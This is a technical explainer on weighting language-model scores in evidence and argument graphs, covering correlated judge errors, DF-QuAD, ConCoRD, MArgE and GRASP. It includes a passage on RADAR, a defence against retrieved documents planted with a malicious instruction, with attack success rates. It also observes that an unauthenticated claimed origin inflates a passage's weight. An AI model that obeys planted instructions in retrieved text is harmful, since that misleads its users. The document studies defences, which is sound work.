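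In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed how records were grouped without changing their content. Wrongly splitting a group added 10 to 33 percentage points to the models' response, and wrongly merging groups removed 9 to 32 points. Correct statements about sources can also have unintended effects. Shao and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which such statements reduced the effect of documents that weren't copies by 0.04 to 0.12 log-odds.

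The source information also has to be trustworthy. Kawada and Kellis found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the text authenticates the claim. A writer could therefore give a passage more weight by calling it an independent investigation. A builder should take source labels from registries or publishers' records, not from the passage itself.

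### Discounting when the dependence is unknown

If no source map is available, a builder can scale down the total, for example by using Saka's rule, which divides it by the square root of the number of passages. By the effective-number formula, that rule is right only if the correlation is 1/(√k + 1), which is 0.33 for four passages and 0.09 for 100. There is no reason for the correlation to fall as the search returns more passages. If it stays at 0.3, 100 passages provide as much evidence as 3.3 independent ones, but the square-root rule counts them as ten.

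Covariance intersection, a method from sensor tracking, is the most cautious approach. It combines estimates so that the result is not overconfident, however correlated their errors are, provided that the uncertainty given for each estimate is correct. It counts k equally precise sources as one. The drawback is that it discards all the corroboration from sources that really are independent.

A range may be more informative than a single guess. With a prior of 0.5, the coffee passages give a probability of 0.75 if they are fully dependent, 0.91 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.989 if they are independent. A system that acts above 0.7 would make the same decision in all three cases, while one that acts above 0.95 would need more information about the sources. But a uniform discount only pulls the total towards the prior, so it could not have reversed the sign in the example of the three columns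 and two trials.

Builders can estimate shared scorer error from labelled edges if they label several edges for each claim. With four edges for each of 100 claims, an estimated correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.055 if the errors are roughly normal. Ten edges would then be worth between 2.1 and 3.7 independent ones. Builders can't estimate source dependence from the same labels, because a model can label every copy of a mistaken study correctly. For that, they need claims whose truth is known and a record of which passages share a source.

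### Scoring each edge with several models

Averaging scores from different models reduces shared scorer error only if the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Five small open models with two prompts each made ten judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. By the effective-number formula, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were as correlated between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style, so adding prompts helps little.

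Stronger models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also reports higher correlations among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Hossain and colleagues found little benefit from using different developers' models within the strongest group, where the correlation was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

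Using a different type of model may not make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with services that return probabilities directly, such as Jev. The language models also made nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

Adding five small open models to six strong ones made the errors more varied, raising the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting without the others. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The effective number measures how varied the errors are, not how frequent, so a builder should also compare the accuracy of the combined scores on labelled edges.

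Using 11 models multiplies the number of calls by 11 but does not correct for dependence between sources. If a trial's conclusion is wrong and five passages repeat it, better scoring will only increase the system's confidence that all five support the claim.

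## Graph systems that use model scores, and their tests

Several research systems build graphs from model scores to reach verdicts. Some put the scores on the edges, as in the coffee example. Others put them on the nodes, so each argument has its own strength and the edge records only which side the argument is on. Researchers have mostly tested these systems by counting correct final answers, which is weak evidence about the scores themselves.

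### Scores on edges

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that uses NLI scores to make a model's answers agree with each other. ConCoRD takes answers and their probabilities from a question-answering model and uses a separate NLI model to estimate how each pair of answers is related. A solver then searches for the set of answers with the highest score. Each answer in the set multiplies the score by its odds, and each relation that the set violates multiplies it by 1 − q, where q is the NLI model's probability for that relation.

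Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, so their odds are 2.33 and 9, and the NLI model gives a probability of 0.95 that they contradict each other. The score for keeping both answers is 2.33 × 9 × 0.05 = 1.05, while the score for keeping only the second is 9, so the solver drops the first. If the probability of contradiction were 0.5, the score for keeping both would be 10.5, and the solver would keep both.

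On 12,636 yes-or-no facts about 85 entities, such as whether a lion can drink liquids, ConCoRD raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy suited to sets where most answers are "no") from 0.831 to 0.914 for one model and from 0.855 to 0.931 for a larger one. On questions about images, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. These gains don't require calibrated NLI probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues used labelled questions to tune how much the NLI scores count relative to the answer probabilities, which can partly compensate for general overconfidence. With hand-collected relations in place of the NLI model's, the F1 scores were only 0.862 and 0.905, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous weights because it changed which relations were in the graph as well as their weights.

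*RADAR* protects a search-based question-answering system from planted documents. A language model extracts a short answer from each document, and an NLI model scores pairs of answers for entailment and contradiction. A program then divides the documents into a kept group and a rejected group so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty for rejecting a document is larger if it agrees with the others and ranks high in the search results. The penalty for keeping it is larger if it contradicts documents that many others agree with. Putting two documents in different groups adds a penalty equal to their entailment score.

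Suppose documents 1 and 2 agree, with an entailment score of 0.9, and document 3 has a score of only 0.05 with each of them. The penalties for rejecting documents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the penalties for keeping them are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Rejecting only document 3 gives a total penalty of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40, whereas keeping all three gives 1.0.

In a test on questions about current events, the top-ranked of ten documents contained a malicious instruction. The undefended system answered 25% of the questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 74%. With RADAR, it answered 69% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 11%. An earlier defence that also checks for contradictions reached the same accuracy and gave the attacker's answer to 15%.

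A coherence graph connects statements by how well they fit together, without separating evidence from claims. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, prompts a language model to rate the consistency of pairs of statements from −1 to 1, and usually takes the median of 25 to 50 responses as the edge weight. A program then splits the statements into two groups with the lowest possible total weight between them. The coherence of a split is the negative of that total.

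One example uses six statements about ending the war in Ukraine, taken from a White House meeting in February 2025. The best split separated three pairs with weights of −1 and three with weights of 0.5, for a coherence of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If every weight were rounded to 1 or −1, the same split would score 0, no better than leaving all six statements together. Continuous weights therefore mattered, but there is no agreed answer to check them against. The split also doesn't show which group to believe, so Huntsman accepted the one containing a statement he considered objectively true.

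### Scores on nodes and the DF-QuAD rule

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) introduced argumentative language models, which write their own arguments for and against a claim so that people can inspect and contest the arguments behind a verdict. The model also states a base score from 0 to 1 for each argument. The prompt asks both how well the argument supports or refutes the claim and how accurate it is, so a low score could mean that the argument is false, irrelevant or both.

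DF-QuAD, the usual rule for combining the scores, first merges the arguments on each side with the at-least-one formula from earlier:

combined score = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

Let S be the combined score of the supporters, A that of the attackers, and b the claim's own base score. Then

strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is larger, and b − b(A − S) if A is larger.

If an argument has supporters or attackers of its own, the program applies the rule to that argument first. An argument with a base score of 0.9 and one attacker at 0.4 would drop to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.54 before affecting the claim.

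Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has supporters at 0.9 and 0.8, so S = 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. The system labels the claim true if its strength is above 0.5.

| Attacker's score | S − A | Strength of the claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.515 | True |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.495 | False |

The verdict depends on whether the model wrote 0.95 or 0.99. Stated probabilities cluster at a few high values, so that difference may be meaningless.

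The rule is so sensitive there because, when the claim starts at 0.5, the side with the larger sum of −ln(1 − v) wins. A score of 0.8 contributes 1.61, 0.9 contributes 2.30, 0.95 contributes 3.00 and 0.99 contributes 4.61. Raising one score from 0.95 to 0.99 has the same effect as adding another argument at 0.8. ConCoRD has the same weakness, because its penalty for violating a relation is also 1 − q.

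Extra evidence can make a DF-QuAD verdict less secure. For the four coffee passages, the combined scores of 0.98 and 0.81 give a strength of 0.59. Adding a second passage like each of the four moves both combined scores closer to 1 and lowers the strength to 0.52.

### A comparison of scoring methods

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways of scoring the arguments. They tested three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini) on 500 claims from each of three datasets, which covered common misconceptions, questions that take several steps to answer, and medicine. Each claim's base score was either fixed at 0.5 or stated by the model, and the graph had either one or two layers of arguments. The combinations of model, dataset, base score and number of layers make 36 configurations.

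The alternatives to a stated score were semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ. All three generate ten versions of a text and measure how much their meanings vary, on the theory that more variation indicates more uncertainty. Semantic entropy also needs token probabilities, so Zhou and colleagues couldn't use it with GPT-4o mini.

Stated scores had the best accuracy in 25 of 36 configurations, including one tie with LUQ, and were not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. LUQ was best in 10, including the tie, and semantic entropy and eccentricity were best in one each. Stated scores led by at most 14.6 percentage points and trailed by at most 2.8.

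The averages below leave out semantic entropy because it covers only two models.

| Method for scoring arguments | Accuracy, claim fixed at 0.5 | Accuracy, claim's score stated |
|---|---|---|
| Stated score | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| LUQ | 57.4% | 67.2% |
| Eccentricity | 50.8% | 64.4% |

Eccentricity did about as well as random scores when the claim's score was fixed at 0.5. The stated scores clearly did better, so they contain information about which side has the better argument. But even eccentricity reached 64.4% in the right-hand column, because every method there used the same stated score for the claim. Much of the accuracy in that column therefore comes from asking the model about the claim directly.

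The Brier scores are less favourable. Stated scores were best in 18 configurations, LUQ in 9, semantic entropy in 7 and eccentricity in 2. In 11 configurations, stated scores had a Brier score above 0.25, the score a system would get by answering 0.5 to everything. Seven of these used Llama, and the other four used Gemma on medical claims. GPT-4o mini, the most accurate of the three models, stayed below 0.25 in every configuration.

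Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they note that rescaling probably handicapped the rival methods. Those methods don't produce numbers between 0 and 1, so the researchers sorted the raw values into 20 equal groups and spread the groups evenly over that range. This could easily harm calibration but is less likely to explain the gap in accuracy. In nine configurations, the claim was fixed at 0.5 and had one supporter and one attacker, so the verdict depended only on which of the two scored higher. Rescaling keeps that order unless both scores fall into the same group. Stated scores still averaged 64.2% accuracy in these configurations, compared with 57.5% for LUQ.

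A more likely explanation is that the other methods measure something else. A model that knows ten good arguments for a claim may write a different one each time, and a method based on variation would then give it a low score. None of the methods uses the token probability of a support or oppose label, so the study doesn't show how stated and token probabilities compare.

### Arguments from several models

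*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) merges arguments from several models into one graph. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini each wrote up to three arguments about a claim, and in some versions further arguments about those. GPT-4o mini rated each argument with one of seven verbal labels, which a fixed mapping converted to numbers from 0.05 for "uncertain" to 0.95 for "certain". DF-QuAD then computed the strength of the claim. The table gives accuracy on 500 claims of each kind.

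| System | Misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim fixed at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini asked directly | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, claim scored by GPT-4o mini | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Scoring the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, far more than any other design choice. Compared with asking GPT-4o mini directly, the full system was 3.5 points more accurate on misconceptions and 1.0 point more accurate on multi-step questions, but 2.7 points less accurate on medicine. The MArgE figures use whichever of two merging methods did better, which favours MArgE slightly.

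Changing the conversion table alone can reverse a verdict. Two supporters rated "almost certain" count as 0.80 each and combine to 0.96, so they narrowly outweigh one "certain" attacker at 0.95. If the table had set "certain" to 0.97, the attacker would win. Weak arguments also add up, so nine supporters with the lowest possible rating of 0.05 would raise an unopposed claim from 0.5 to 0.68.

DF-QuAD was 2.8 to 5.8 points more accurate than another rule, the quadratic energy model, on the same kinds of graph when the claim was scored. When the claim was fixed at 0.5, the two rules' accuracies differed by at most 1.4 points.

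Other systems get their scores differently. In *ART*, a judge model compares arguments in pairs, which avoids relying on round numbers. The system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) learns its base scores and can return "uncertain" as well as "true" and "false". *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) applies argument graphs to answers based on retrieved documents, which brings the graphs closer to an evidence graph. *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) learns weights for both nodes and edges from labelled examples, without any language model scores.

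### Why accuracy at a threshold does not establish calibration

Most of these tests count a verdict as right if the claim's strength is on the correct side of 0.5. A system that gave 0.51 to every true claim and 0.49 to every false one would have perfect accuracy. Its Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5.

The argument scores can also be badly wrong without affecting accuracy. Suppose the claim starts at 0.5 and there is one layer of arguments. Replacing every score v with 1 − (1 − v)^k, for any positive k, multiplies both sides' sums of −ln(1 − v) by k, so the same side wins. The table applies this to the earlier example.

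| Value of k | Supporters | Attacker | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 and 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.541 |
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.99 and 0.96 | 0.9975 | 0.501 |

All three versions would classify every claim in a test set the same way, but at most one could be calibrated. The court-case test described earlier showed a similar difference between ranking and calibration.

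In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, when Llama stated a score for the claim instead of starting from 0.5, accuracy rose in five of six comparisons, but the Brier score, a measure of probability quality, got worse in all six. On multi-step questions with one layer of arguments, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 60.0%, while the Brier score worsened from 0.239 to 0.324.

Brier scores on claims are therefore more informative than accuracy, but they test only the final claim score. That score could be reasonable even if the argument scores are overconfident, because the rule may pull results towards 0.5. Testing the argument scores would require labels for the arguments, and these datasets have labels only for the claims.

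### Agreement between models

Another kind of test checks whether different models produce the same graph. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, prompted six language models to score every ordered pair of arguments in a debate from 0 to 1 for how strongly one attacks the other. GRASP starts every argument at a strength of 1 and updates all the strengths repeatedly:

strength = (1 + β × total defence) / (1 + α × total attack)

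Each attack counts in proportion to the attacker's strength, and an attack on an attacker counts as defence. With α = 1, a single full-strength attack would reduce an undefended argument from 1 to 0.5. In one worked example, where another argument attacks the attacker, the defended argument's strength settles at 0.84.

Across 300 machine-written debates, GRASP rankings from two models put about 81% of argument pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau about 0.62). When the models read the whole debate and ranked the arguments directly, they agreed on about 66% of pairs (tau about 0.31 to 0.34). Defining the ranking criterion in the prompt did not bring direct ranking close to GRASP's level of agreement.

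Averaging alone would produce part of this improvement. Each argument's rank draws on 19 or 39 incoming attack scores, so a model's random errors partly cancel. The rankings also closely followed the total incoming attack, with a correlation of about −0.96. Averaging would not remove an error that all the models share, and such an error would make the models agree more.

The models gave attacks similar relative scores but different absolute scores. Most correlations between two models' attack scores were between 0.55 and 0.95. Yet in one debate, some models scored at least 95% of pairs above zero, while others scored only 50% to 65% above zero. When Misra and colleagues kept only attacks scored above 0.6, the models' graphs clearly differed. A cut-off chosen for one model is therefore unlikely to suit another, and adding their raw scores together would give more influence to the models that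 score high.

The attack scores matched human-written debates moderately well. On 12 pages of a debate website, editors had paired each of 152 points with a counterpoint. The average attack score was 0.756 for these counterpoints and 0.382 for the other arguments on the page, with an AUROC of 0.829. But a typical page has about 25 arguments, so the counterpoint adds 0.756 to the total attack on its point, while the other 23 or so together add about 8.9. Some of those are real attacks from the opposing side, but a modest upward bias in the other arguments' scores could still outweigh the counterpoint.

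GRASP scores did not predict which side people found more convincing. In a test on 5,717 online debates, they matched the winner 49.3% of the time, and their correlation with the margin of victory was −0.009. Always choosing the side opposing the motion would have been right about 59% of the time, based on the full set of 6,967 debates. Misra and colleagues conclude that withstanding attacks in a graph is different from persuading people. That is plausible, but the attack scores in this test came from RoBERTa, an older NLI model, instead of the six language models. Poor scores on long debate posts could have produced the same result.

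### Comparisons with simpler scores

If continuous scores are useful, a graph with them should perform better than the same graph with hard labels, constant scores or shuffled scores. None of the main experiments described here included all three comparisons, and the partial comparisons provide little evidence that continuous scores help.

*RADAR* comes closest to a test with shuffled scores. In one experiment, it replaced some of the NLI outputs at random and repeated the attack with ten documents.

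| NLI outputs replaced | Attack in first document: right answer | Attack in first document: attacker's answer | Attack in tenth document: right answer | Attack in tenth document: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 11% | 75% | 5% |
| 10% | 67% | 10% | 74% | 6% |
| 30% | 68% | 12% | 73% | 6% |
| 50% | 64% | 18% | 78% | 7% |

Replacing half the scores lowered accuracy by five points in one case and raised it by three in the other. The percentages are whole numbers, so there were probably about 100 questions, and the standard error would be four or five points. Replacing the scores did make the attacker's answer more common when the attack was in the top document, so the NLI scores probably help in that case. But most of the retrieved documents were genuine, a later step removes answers that differ from the rest in wording, and a language model writes the final answer. The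 system can therefore answer correctly even with poor edge weights, so its accuracy is weak evidence about those weights.

Misra and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted edges on the same graphs. In the test on convincing debaters, a method that added up attack scores was right 50.8% of the time, and one that only counted attacks was right 50.7% of the time. Neither beat the simple rule of choosing the opposing side. The count included every pair with a score above zero, and an NLI model gives almost every pair some probability of contradiction, so the count was a poor version of hard labels. On artificial graphs, the same two methods broke 22.8% and 23.3% of the required orderings, but the researchers made up the weights themselves, so that comparison gives no evidence about a model's scores.

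For their own graph, builders can compare the full system with four simpler versions:

- Hard labels: every edge is 1, 0 or −1.
- Constants: every edge gets the average score for its label.
- Shuffled scores: edges with the same label exchange scores at random.
- No graph: the model judges the claim directly.

Replacing the scores with constants tests whether differences between edges matter beyond the label. Shuffling the scores tests this too, while preserving how widely they vary. The shuffling has to move scores between claims, because if passages A and B for the coffee claim exchanged scores, a plain sum would stay the same, and so would a DF-QuAD result with one layer of arguments. The direct judgment matters because much of the accuracy of argumentative models seems to come from the claim's own score.

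Each version needs its own correction, fitted on separate claims, before the builder compares Brier scores. Otherwise one version could win just because its numbers are on a better scale. The builder should also test all versions on the same claims, since any difference in accuracy between two versions then comes from the claims on which they disagree. If they reach different verdicts on 50 of 500 claims, one version has to be right on at least 33 of those 50 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. That is a lead of 3.2 percentage points, about three times MArgE's advantage over GPT-4o mini on multi-step questions.
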